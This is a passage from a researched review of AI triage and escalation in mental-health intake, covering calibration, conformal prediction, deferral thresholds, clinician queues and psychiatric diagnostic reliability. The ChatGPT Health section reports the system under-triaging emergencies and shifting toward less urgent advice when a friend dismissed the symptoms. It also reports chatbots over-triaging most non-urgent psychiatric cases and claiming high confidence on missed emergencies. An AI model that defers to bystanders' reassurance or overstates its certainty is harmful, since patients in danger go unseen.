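Adaptive sampling lowered the false positive rate on AEGIS from 0.159 with one call to 0.095, which Karnam and Joshi describe as a 40% reduction. The difference is three responses, and the 95% confidence intervals (0.079–0.294 and 0.037–0.221) overlap widely. Three agents making one call each, without repeated sampling, removed two of the seven false positives. Adaptive sampling also escalated two more safe responses, so some of the improvement may be false alarms that still reached a clinician, labelled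 as escalations. False positives and escalations together total 11 cases for one call and 10 for adaptive sampling, which needed 80 to 90 calls per text.

On the Reddit posts, the false positive rate fell only slightly, from 23.7% to 22.7%. In every working condition, between 28% and 30% of the unsafe AEGIS responses went undetected, as did the same five SuicideWatch posts.

Karnam and Joshi attribute the misses mainly to label noise, meaning errors in the reference standard. Some AEGIS responses labelled unsafe were appropriate refusals by a chatbot. Of the five SuicideWatch posts, two were by people who denied suicidal intent despite severe distress, two were by people who expressed distress indirectly, and one was by someone asking how to help another person. The explanation is convincing for the refusals and the post about helping someone else, but weaker for the other four posts, because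 a clinician would want to talk to someone in severe distress even if they denied suicidal intent.

The paper also suggests that the missed posts are ambiguous, but the method should detect ambiguity. If the model's answers had varied between "safe" and "unsafe", the budget would have run out and the post would have gone to the next agent. Instead, an agent settled on "safe" every time. Incorrect labels would produce this pattern, and so would a model that consistently misjudges such posts. Only a clinician who reads the posts can tell which explanation is right.

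### What the guarantee covers

The mathematical guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, an agent never eliminates the correct label, where "correct" means the label the model would give most often over many samples. The guarantee therefore covers errors from sampling the model too few times, but not cases where the model's most frequent label is wrong for the patient. If the model would call the patient with the cat "safe" in 98% of runs, more sampling only makes the agent more certain of "safe".

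The same limit applies to the claim that total errors grow only logarithmically with the number of patients. The proof compares the system with an ideal policy chosen with knowledge of how often the model would give each label, so it doesn't count mistakes that the ideal policy would also make. If a model misses 5 in every 50 posts like those from SuicideWatch, it will miss about 100 in 1,000 and 200 in 2,000.

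Even for sampling errors, the claim depends on how δ is set. The system does not improve with practice, because calls about one patient give no information about the next. The proof keeps sampling errors rare by setting δ to 1/T, where T is now the total number of patients, so a larger service must make more calls per patient or escalate a larger share of patients. If δ is instead fixed at 0.05, the upper bound on the number of sampling errors grows in proportion to the number of patients.

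Escalating when the agent is undecided is still a good rule, because the usual alternative is to force an answer. Karnam and Joshi suggest recording whether the budget ran out or the model chose "escalate", which would give the clinician more information about the case. The patient might also be able to settle the matter by answering another question, and *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) treats asking as a separate action.

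### Calibrated probability

A model's score has to be compared with outcomes to show what it means for real patients. Among Lin's raters, typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked participants almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. Yet out of 100 people, of whom 30 screen positive, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one, because Qwen's raw scores run too low and Mistral's too high.

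Lin used just 40 participants with known PHQ-8 scores to reset each rater's threshold so that it flagged about the right share of people. Accuracy on the other participants rose from 61% to 75%, and the probability that two raters disagreed about a person fell from 40% to 20%. But moving a threshold doesn't change how a rater ranks people, so a depressed person near the bottom of the list stays there. Another adjustment, linear regression, reduced disagreement to 16%, but its median sensitivity was only 42%.

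A calibration can also stop working in a new setting. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) notes that accurate models can be poorly calibrated when the data change. Lin applied calibrations from interviews led by a human operator to interviews led by software and transcribed automatically. Subtracting each rater's earlier average error reduced the share flagged from 51% to 23%, although 34% were positive. Thresholds set by the share of positives transferred better and flagged 37%.

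Small technical changes can also alter a model's decisions. When Lin ran Qwen2.5 7B in a compressed form with different software, a median of 21% of its decisions changed. Lin therefore recommends validating the system as a new instrument after any change of model, software, transcription or wording.

A probability that is exactly calibrated across all patients can still be wrong for a group of them. Suppose software gives 1,000 patients a 4% probability of acute danger, and 40 of them are in danger. If 100 of the patients recently left a psychiatric ward, and 20 of the 40 are among them, the risk is 20% for that group and about 2% for the others. With the harm values from the earlier example, the service escalates only above 4.8%, so all 1,000 patients get a routine appointment. Calibrating separately for recently discharged patients would fix this, but only if someone thought to check that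 group and had enough cases.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, rather than attaching a probability to one answer. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the standard version, which needs only a score for how badly each answer fits and a collection of past cases with known answers.

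Suppose intake software assigns a probability to each of three routes, and a clinic has 19 past patients for whom clinicians determined the right route. Each patient's score is 1 minus the probability the software gave to the right route, so a high score means the software considered that route unlikely. For a 90% target, the clinic takes the 18th lowest score (0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18). If that score is 0.80, then for a new patient the software keeps every route with a probability of at least 0.20.

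| | Routine appointment | Early appointment | Same-day call | Routes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | Routine |
| Patient B | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 | Routine, same-day call |

The software can settle Patient A's case and send Patient B to a clinician. The set can also be empty with other scores and thresholds. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) treats an empty set as a sign that a case is too unusual to classify.

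The method works because, if the new patient is comparable to the 19 earlier ones, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 possible places in the order. It therefore has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 18, however good or bad the model is. A bad model needs larger sets to reach that probability, so more patients go to a clinician.

Patient A could still be in danger, since the guarantee allows the set to be wrong for 10% of patients and doesn't limit which ones. With 1,000 patients, about 100 sets can leave out the right route, and these could include the sets for all 40 patients in danger. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warns that easy cases can get more coverage than promised while hard cases get less, and that an exact guarantee for each case is impossible without strong assumptions.

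The cases that software settles alone may have a higher error rate than the overall 10%. If the software makes 100 errors in 1,000 patients, but gives half of them several possible routes that always include the right one, all 100 errors fall among the 500 it settles alone, a rate of 20%.

A clinic can instead calibrate on past patients who were in danger, and require the prediction set to include a same-day call for 99% of them. This addresses the most important error, missing a patient in danger, but it requires at least 99 past patients who were in danger. If 4% of patients are in danger, the clinic needs reliable labels for about 2,500 patients to find that many.

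The method is harder to apply to an adaptive interview, because the past cases have to be comparable to the new one. The software's score depends on the transcript, which depends on the questions the software asked. The way the software picks questions therefore has to stay the same from calibration through use. If a developer changes it, they can't reuse the old calibration or recompute it from old transcripts, because the earlier patients never answered the new questions.

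The guarantee also covers only a single judgement, made at a point fixed in advance. Software that checks after each of 20 answers and stops as soon as only one route remains has 20 chances to stop on a wrong one. The simplest correction divides the permitted 10% error rate by 20, which leaves 0.5% per check and raises the minimum number of past cases from 9 to 199. A developer could instead freeze the stopping rule along with the questions and calibrate only the final judgement.

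Medical studies have so far mostly tested conformal prediction on exam questions, where nobody chooses the next question. Machcha and colleagues set aside 30% of each dataset for calibration and aimed for 90% coverage. *Mind the Gap* (2025) built prediction sets from repeated samples of clinical questions, with the same target, and reported coverage by medical specialty, which can reveal weak groups that an average hides. For Llama 3.1 70B, a set contained every option that made up at least 35% of the samples. With this score, a self-consistent error produces a set containing only one wrong answer, which looks the same as a confident correct judgement. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) uses a conformal threshold to decide whether a model should answer or abstain, and it too assumes that past and new cases are comparable.

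### Unfamiliar and atypical patients

If software can be trusted only with patients like those in its tests, one safeguard is to measure how unusual each new patient is and escalate those who differ too much from the tested patients. A program can do this by turning each conversation into a list of numbers and computing its distance to the nearest past conversations. This may catch a patient who writes in an unexpected language or describes a rare combination of symptoms.

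Measuring how far a message is from familiar text won't always reveal an unreliable judgement. *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (Garcia, Chua and Brah, 2025) describes patients for whom this check would fail. One, who has paranoid schizophrenia, writes that a cartel is after them and asks what to do. From most people, this would be a report of real danger, and the usual answer is to contact the police or hide, but that answer may strengthen this patient's delusion. The check can't distinguish the two cases because the message is the same in both.

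Garcia and colleagues discuss how patients interpret a chatbot's replies, but problems of interpretation also affect triage. Software that classifies a patient's message as a crime report would send the patient to the wrong kind of help. The software could ask about earlier episodes, but some patients don't recognise their symptoms as symptoms.

Training on psychiatric data would help with common patterns of illness, but Garcia and colleagues argue that it would not be enough for patients they call "atypically atypical", whose circumstances are unusual even for their diagnosis. They describe a patient with severe anxiety and occasional paranoia who panics when routines break down. Heavy snow has closed the only shop nearby, medication is running low, and the partner who usually helps is stranded at work. A chatbot that knows the diagnosis but not the circumstances might suggest calling the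 partner, which could make the patient feel more isolated. A short message from this patient might leave out these circumstances and look like ordinary anxiety.

Garcia and colleagues partly accept the objection that clinicians also rely on patterns and misjudge unusual patients. They also acknowledge that the person in the snowstorm could not have seen a therapist either. Their stronger point is that a clinician can notice a tense face or an odd manner and pursue it, even if the patient calls the subject unimportant.

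Since they expect no technical fix to remove the problem, they propose limiting where software may be used. Under their "dynamic contextual certification", approval applies to a particular use with a particular group of patients under particular supervision. It proceeds in four phases:

1. Clinicians closely supervise a pilot in a low-risk setting, such as support for mild depression, to find out where the system starts to fail.
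2. The system moves to a neighbouring group, such as patients with both depression and anxiety, and trained staff test it again there.
3. Wider use begins, but only for the combinations of use and patient group that have passed.
4. Monitoring continues, and a model update, a new patient group or a newly discovered harm leads to re-evaluation and, if necessary, withdrawal of approval.

Certifying a model for specific patient groups fits the evidence on calibration better than a single approval does, since Lin found that one software change can alter a fifth of a model's decisions. It would also let intake software send patients from uncertified groups to a clinician regardless of the model's confidence score. The AMIE study in Boston already set a similar limit by excluding mental health complaints.

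The proposed pilot among low-risk patients would include too few emergencies to show how reliably the software detects them at intake. If 10 of 1,000 patients are in danger and the software finds all 10, its true detection rate could still be as low as 69%. The later phases therefore need higher-risk patients, with a clinician assessing every one of them independently of the software.

The other gap is harder to close, because someone applying the boundary has to know which group a patient belongs to before the intake has established what is wrong. A referral letter or an old record may show a history of psychosis, but a person who refers themselves for low mood may have no record and may not mention the cartel until the tenth question, if at all. Researchers cannot yet reliably tell from the conversation alone that a patient is outside the group for which the software was tested.

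## Where to set the threshold for calling a clinician

Even if the software's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, the service has to decide how high a patient's risk of serious harm must be before it calls a clinician. Whether a 1% risk is enough, for example, depends on what a review costs and how much harm it prevents.

### Chow's reject option

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to classify a case, which researchers call the reject option. Franc, Prusa and Voracek explain in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) that the classifier should reject a case when the expected penalty for its best answer exceeds the penalty for rejecting. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for a rejection, the classifier should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

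At intake, a rejected case goes to a clinician. Let p be the probability that the patient has a serious need, c the cost of a clinician's review and H the harm of a miss. Settling the case without a clinician has an expected cost of pH. Escalating costs c, plus the harm to patients whose need the reviewer also overlooks. If reviewers catch a share e of the patients in need, the software should escalate when:

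pH > c + p(1 − e)H

This simplifies to:

p > c / (eH)

The threshold is the burden of a review divided by the harm that a review averts for a patient in need. If the harm of a miss is 200 times the burden of a review and reviewers catch every case, the threshold is 1/200, or 0.5%. If reviewers catch only 60% of cases, it rises to 1/120, or about 0.83%, because each review averts less harm on average.

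The earlier example with a threshold of 4.8% used different costs and counted a cost only for unnecessary calls. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) does the same. Its threshold is the cost of an unnecessary referral divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a missed emergency, so if a missed emergency costs ten times as much as an unnecessary referral, the threshold is 1/11. When a miss costs 200 times as much as a review, the threshold is 1/201 if only unnecessary reviews count as a cost and 1/200 if every review does, so the choice makes almost no difference.

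In Chow's problem, a classifier that estimates a 97% chance that a patient is in danger doesn't need to reject the case, because it can answer "in danger". Intake software has to call a clinician for a patient like this as well as for doubtful cases, because it can't treat the patient itself.

The cost of a review can also vary. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) defines the cost of rejection as a function of the individual case. If a review costs 5 at night because someone has to wake a clinician, the night threshold becomes 2.5%, and the system calls a clinician for a patient at 1% at noon but not at midnight. A service that finds this unacceptable needs to pay for night staff.

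### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assumes that every case is equally useful to hand over. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) dropped this assumption in *Predict Responsibly*. In their approach, learning to defer, the software also estimates how well the expert would do on each case. They prove that the reject option is the special case in which the expert's expected loss is always the same. Their example is a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patient may be better off with the model's answer than with a referral.

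Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the exact rule for when all errors are equally serious and consulting the expert carries no penalty. The software should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds a penalty for consulting each expert to that expert's expected error and picks the expert with the lowest total. An intake service could use this to choose between a nurse and a psychiatrist.

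Suppose a clinician has time to review two of these three invented patients:

| | Software right | Clinician right | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives vague answers about suicide, will take a call | 70% | 90% | +20 points |
| Gives contradictory answers, cannot be reached | 55% | 50% | −5 points |
| Has old hospital records that only the clinician can open | 85% | 99% | +14 points |

If the software chooses patients only by how uncertain its assessments are, it sends the clinician the first two, for a total gain of 15 points. The gain rises to 34 points if the software also factors in what the clinician can add, because it then sends the first and third.

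Mozannar and Sontag also show that it can be a mistake to train the model first and add the deferral rule afterwards. A simple model trained on two very different groups may fit neither well. If the expert handles one group perfectly, the model should specialise in the other, but it can do that only if developers train the model and the deferral rule together.

In 2023, Google researchers applied the idea to medical images with CoDoC, a system used to choose, for each scan, between the AI's reading and the clinicians'. On historical data from breast screening in the UK, it reduced false positives by 25% without increasing missed cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. Learning to defer needs past cases with both the expert's decision and the right answer. In breast screening, the right answer can be found in later records of who had cancer, but in psychiatry it is often just another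 expert's opinion. Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers because real decision data were hard to obtain.

### A cohort of 10,000 intakes

The consequences of a threshold depend on how many patients need a clinician. Suppose a service does 10,000 intakes, 2% of the patients need a clinician, and the software has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Needs an expert | Does not | Total |
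|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 190 | 490 | 680 |
| **No alert** | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |
| **Total** | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

At 15 minutes each, the 680 reviews take 170 clinician hours. Only 28% of the alerts are genuine, even though 95% specificity would be excellent for this kind of software. At 88% specificity, which the adaptive depression test reached against healthy volunteers, there would be 1,176 false alerts instead of 490.

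If each review counts as 1 and each miss as 200, and reviewers catch everything, the policy's total is 680 + 10 × 200 = 2,680. The total would be 40,000 if clinicians reviewed nobody and 10,000 if they reviewed everyone. To find the last ten patients, clinicians would have to review the 9,320 without an alert, or 932 for each patient found. That makes sense only if a miss is at least 932 times as bad as a review.

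If reviewers catch only 60% of the genuine cases the software flags, 114 of the 200 patients get the help they need. Of the other 86, the software misses 10 and the reviewers miss 76.

### How a threshold becomes a queue

Most services set the threshold by how many cases their clinicians can review, rather than by putting a number on the harm of a missed suicide. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule. If the software must settle at least a given share of cases on its own (the automation rate), the best policy is still for it to keep the cases with the lowest expected harm and send those above a cut-off to a clinician.

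A staffing level implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a review. Suppose the service has only 100 clinician hours, enough for 400 reviews, and the 400th-riskiest patient has a 2% probability of serious need. The service is acting as if a miss were only 50 times as bad as a review. If its managers believe a miss is 200 times as bad, they should hire enough clinicians to review everyone with a probability above 0.5%.

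When several cases tie at the cut-off, Franc and colleagues use a lottery to choose among them. Ties could be common with a score based on item 9 of the PHQ-9, which has only four possible answers. Asking the tied patients another question would be easier to defend than a lottery.

Alerts also arrive one at a time, so clinicians cannot rank them all in advance and a queue forms. In the simplest queueing model, one clinician is on duty, alerts arrive at random and reviews vary widely in length. If the clinician is busy for a share ρ of the time, then:

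average wait = average review time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

With 200 hours of staff time for the 170 hours of reviews, the clinician is busy 85% of the time and the average wait is 15 × 0.85 / 0.15 = 85 minutes. A drop in specificity from 95% to 94% adds 98 false alerts, which keeps the clinician busy 97% of the time and raises the average wait to almost nine hours. At 93%, the reviews take more hours than the staff have, and the queue keeps growing. These waits count only staffed hours, so nights and weekends add to them.

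Clinicians can see the patients with the highest scores first. This protects patients whom the software correctly scores as high-risk, but those it scores too low wait even longer.

A long wait can turn a correct alert into a miss, because the patient may come to harm or stop answering the phone before the clinician calls. Alert fatigue can do the same, because clinicians who see mostly false alarms start to give each alert less attention. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the 190 genuine cases, or 171. The service then lowers its threshold, which raises sensitivity to 98% but reduces specificity to 88%. It now gets 1,372 alerts, of which 196 are genuine, and handling them takes 343 hours. If the heavier load reduces the share of genuine cases that reviewers catch to below 87%, the more sensitive system helps fewer patients than the old one.

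So a service can't expect the number of cases its reviewers catch under a light workload to hold in the formula at the new threshold. Studies that run triage models on written cases can't measure this effect, because no clinician handles the alerts.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises consumers on how urgently to see a clinician, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it within four days of the launch. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with findings such as laboratory results and one without. The researchers collected 960 responses by running each of these 60 vignettes 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms.

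Three physicians set the correct level of urgency. For half the vignettes they accepted two neighbouring levels. For the other half they accepted only one, with these results:

| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48% |

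ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of the 64 emergency responses, or 52%. In all 33, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The 64 responses behind the study's headline figure come from four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the system under-triaged none of 128 responses. The study shows that ChatGPT Health could miss emergencies when recognising them depends on how an illness is progressing, but 52% is not a usable estimate of how often it missed emergencies in general.

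When the message included a comment from someone else, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 borderline responses, compared with 8 of 240 without one. Ramaswamy and colleagues say most of the shifts were towards less urgent care, but it was a small majority (21 of 40). Nearly all the shifted recommendations with a comment (30 of 32) stayed within the range that the physicians accepted. The effect still matters for psychiatry, where families often play down symptoms and many cases are borderline.

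### Retests and replies

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) object that the test made the system choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. They ran one variant of each of the same 60 vignettes through six other models. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt, 50% when they answered a patient-style message in free text, and 21% when they answered the same message with a single letter.

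The scorers classed every free-text "miss" as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Much of this advice was to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department under certain conditions, such as high ketones. A physician who checked two of these answers considered them safe and disagreed with the original study's view that the asthma patient needed the emergency department. Some of the measured error is therefore disagreement between doctors. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in their region, so they cannot show that its errors came from the format.

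Their objection is also weaker for intake software than for a consumer chatbot, which can give conditional advice and wait for a reply. Intake software eventually has to put the patient in one queue, and a forced choice tests that decision.

Yamin and colleagues examined whether the problem was the model's medical judgement or its threshold. They asked GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, and newer models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. The models ranked patients very well, giving a random emergency a higher probability than a random non-emergency in 95% to 99% of pairs, depending on the model. When told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, GPT-5-mini sent roughly 50% more emergencies to the right place than ChatGPT Health had, without making more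 unnecessary referrals.

This suggests that much of the under-triage came from a badly placed threshold, which is easier to fix than missing medical knowledge. The threshold does not explain all of it, since ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same rate of false alarms. The good ranking was also measured on the same four emergency vignettes.

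Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues report in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) that OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, under-triaged only 12.5% of emergencies on the same benchmark. In their own study, they gave 15 chatbots 112 psychiatric cases, each as a single message with all the relevant facts. The chatbots under-triaged in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). Across all urgency levels, 763 of the 786 errors were over-triage. For cases that needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots recommended something more urgent 80% of the time.

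The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency about equally well and differed mainly in where they set the cutoffs between levels. Weilnhammer and colleagues worked out a correction for each chatbot, such as reading its "urgent" as "within a week", and applied it to reworded messages about the same cases. Average accuracy rose from 51% to 68%, and no chatbot caught fewer emergencies than before. Whether the corrections work for new patients is unknown.

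The chatbots also rated their confidence as high in all 23 missed emergencies, so a rule that escalated only when they reported uncertainty would have caught none of them.

### Red flags and learned scores

A service can also use red flags, which are fixed triggers that escalate a case whatever else the patient has written. In the Sona study, any answer above zero on item 9 was a red flag. Under Chow's rule, a red flag is justified if patients who show it have a probability of serious need above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5%, more than one in 200 of those patients would need to have a serious need.

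Fixed triggers are predictable, whereas ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, which links to the 988 crisis line, appeared inconsistently. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and it appeared for only four. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history. It appeared in none of the 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results, although blood tests don't measure suicide risk. A rule that displayed the banner at any mention of suicidal thoughts would have shown it for both messages.

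The banner also appeared in only one of the six vignettes in which the patient had named a method, compared with three of the other eight. Ramaswamy and colleagues call this pattern inverted relative to clinical severity. With so few vignettes, the difference could easily be due to chance, but chance could not explain the inconsistency over the pills.

A fixed list of triggers misses any danger not on the list. In the psychiatric study, 17 of the 23 missed emergencies involved a deterioration in the patient's mental state. The chatbots often identified how severe it was, but cited the absence of active suicidal intent or violence to justify a lower urgency. The absence of a red flag should never cancel an escalation that would otherwise happen, though the presence of one should be able to trigger it.

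It makes sense to use red flags together with a learned score, which can pick up combinations of weaker signs. In the cohort of 10,000, suppose a set of red flags has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 97%, and its errors are independent of the score's. If either the red flags or the score can trigger an alert, the service finds 196 of the 200 patients instead of 190, but the number of alerts rises from 680 to about 965. Finding each additional patient takes about 48 more reviews, which is worthwhile if a miss is 200 times as bad as a review. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because both methods will probably miss a patient who hides suicidal thoughts.

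### Who sets the costs

Any threshold for calling a clinician implies a cost ratio, even if nobody writes it down. Yamin and colleagues inferred this ratio from each model's decisions when the prompt didn't mention one. The ratios varied substantially between models and even between reasoning settings of the same model. A clinic that switches to a newer model may therefore change its threshold without knowing it.

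There is no single correct ratio. Yamin and colleagues point out that different ratios may be reasonable for a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a benchmark for triage in Nigerian primary care, scores models under three sets of penalties. One treats a missed emergency as catastrophic, with a penalty of 50, and suits places with plenty of hospital capacity. Another penalizes unnecessary referrals heavily, for places where hospitals are nearly full, and the third falls between the two.

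Developers have a reason to avoid misses, which can lead to lawsuits or news coverage, while clinics and patients bear most of the burden of over-escalation. In psychiatry, over-escalation takes up clinicians' time and may also lead to an unwanted call or a police visit, after which the patient may disclose less. Suppose a miss counts as 200 units of harm, a review as 1 for the clinic, and an unnecessary review as another 4 for the patient. The software should then escalate when 200p > 1 + 4(1 − p). Including the patient's burden raises the threshold from 0.5% to about 2.5%. Patients should provide the values for their side of this calculation, but they also bear the harm of a miss, so they may not want a higher threshold.

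Once a clinic has chosen a ratio, it still has to get the software to follow it. Yamin and colleagues tried stating the ratio in the prompt. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning followed it closely across most of the range. Claude models moved in the right direction but not far enough, and GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning hardly moved. The clinic can instead ask the model only for a probability and apply the threshold outside the model. It can choose the threshold by testing which one would have produced the lowest total of errors, weighted by the ratio, on cases its own clinicians have reviewed. This works even if the probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as they rank patients well.

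Yamin and colleagues suggest that a modest sample of local cases would be enough to set the threshold. Emergencies made up 11% of the vignettes in their main analysis. In an intake service where 2% of patients need escalation, 500 reviewed cases would include about ten such patients, and a single unusual one could move the threshold considerably.

### One threshold for every patient?

A single threshold gives patients at the same risk the same response only if the probabilities are calibrated within each group. Even then, the threshold can seem fair while the software misses patients in danger far more often in one group than in another. Suppose talkative patients in danger usually score above 10% because they describe what is wrong. Guarded patients in danger score 0.4%, as do many guarded patients who are safe. The scores can be calibrated within both groups, but a threshold of 0.5% finds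 nearly all the talkative patients in danger and none of the guarded ones.

Madras and colleagues use a different standard of fairness, which requires each group to have the same false positive and false negative rates. Meeting it here would require a lower threshold for guarded patients, at about 250 reviews for each patient in danger found. Preventing a miss is worth only 200 reviews in this example, so the service has to choose between treating patients at equal risk equally and giving patients in danger the same chance of being found in each group. Asking guarded patients more questions might ease the conflict by separating those in danger from the rest.

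Chow's rule can also set unfair thresholds when review helps some groups less. If clinicians help 80% of patients in need who have a stable phone number and 40% of those who don't, the thresholds are 0.63% and 1.25%. The service would then be slower to call a clinician for people who are already hard to reach. The method of Madras and colleagues has a similar problem. If a doctor's decisions are biased against a group, the software defers fewer of that group's cases to the doctor. Both policies may reduce total harm with current staff, but they also make bad service for one group permanent. It would be better to fix the service, for example by letting patients without a stable number use the chat to book a call.

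There is little data on how performance differs between patient groups. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of responses for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients, but the results are compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients. A real service would also have difficulty measuring such differences. In the cohort of 10,000, a group that makes up a tenth of the patients includes about 20 people in need. Software with a sensitivity of 95% would miss one of them on average. If its sensitivity for that group were only 80%, it would still have a 7% chance of missing no more than one.

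The harm that a review prevents is the hardest number to obtain. An alert log shows whom clinicians called, but not what would have happened to those patients without the call. To find out, a service would have to leave some patients without a review and compare the outcomes. This is easiest to justify for patients at the threshold, where the expected benefit of a review is only just enough to justify doing one, but the service would learn little from such a trial about patients at much higher risk.

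## How reliable the expert's judgement is

The threshold formula includes the share of patients in need whom a reviewing clinician catches, and the earlier examples simply assumed a value for it. The usual argument for escalation also takes for granted that clinicians do better than the software:

1. The software's judgement is unreliable on certain cases.
2. An expert's judgement is more reliable on the same cases.
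3. The expert receives what they need to judge those cases.
4. Therefore, escalating them reduces harm.

The missed emergencies in triage tests support the first premise. The third depends on the handover, which fails if the summary is wrong or the patient doesn't answer the phone. The second premise, that the expert's judgement is better, gets less scrutiny. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychiatrist Daniel Barron describes how training and practice teach clinicians to notice tone of voice, body language and emotional state. In the same collection, Hank Greely argues that AI should have to match how well humans actually do, and that its promoters bear the burden of proof. That is a reasonable burden to place on them, but it doesn't show that the expert is better.

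### How often psychiatrists agree

When one psychiatrist says that a patient has depression and another says the patient doesn't, one of them is wrong, so disagreement between experts limits how accurate they can be. Suppose two clinicians separately interview the same 100 patients:

| | Second clinician: depression | Second clinician: no depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First clinician: depression** | 15 | 15 | 30 |
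| **First clinician: no depression** | 15 | 55 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 70 patients. But if each had picked 30 patients at random, they would still have agreed on about 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of them. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The second clinician confirms only half of the first one's diagnoses. One of them is wrong about each of the 30 disputed patients, so they average at least 15 errors each.

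Agreement on major depression was about this low in the DSM-5 field trials. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports on patients at 11 academic centres who each saw two clinicians on separate occasions. Neither clinician knew of any earlier diagnosis. Both interviewed the patient in their usual way and then went through a computerised checklist of criteria.

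| Diagnosis in adults | Kappa (95% confidence interval) | Range across sites |
|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 (0.59–0.75) | 0.63–0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 (0.45–0.67) | 0.27–0.73 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 (0.43–0.66) | 0.34–0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 (0.34–0.59) | 0.39–0.50 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 (0.27–0.54) | one site |
| Major depression | 0.28 (0.20–0.35) | 0.13–0.42 |
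| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 (0.02–0.36) | one site |

Regier and colleagues call values from 0.40 to 0.59 "good". *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) points out that leading researchers in the 1970s considered only values above 0.7 satisfactory. No diagnosis in the table has a value above 0.7.

The proposed diagnosis of nonsuicidal self-injury in children is especially relevant to triage because it was meant to separate young people who cut themselves without wanting to die from those at serious risk of suicide. At the only site with a precise enough estimate, kappa was −0.03. Another site had a kappa of 0.77, but with so few patients that the true value could have been anywhere from 0.25 to 0.99.

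The kappas measure only agreement on diagnoses, and clinicians who disagree on a diagnosis may still agree on what to do. Regier and colleagues describe how one clinician might diagnose a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, anxiety and alcohol problems, while another attributes all the symptoms to post-traumatic stress disorder. The two might still agree on how soon the patient needs help. Conversely, two clinicians who both diagnose depression may disagree about whether to call the patient tonight.

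The clinicians also had just one interview and little information from anyone else. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, notes that the trials did not test whether reliability improves when the same clinician sees a patient repeatedly. More structured interviews might also improve reliability. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, 60 people had a structured interview twice, and kappa was 0.77 for major depression and 0.71 for generalised anxiety disorder. However, repeatable answers can still be wrong. For example, an interview with no questions about mania will miss bipolar disorder every time.

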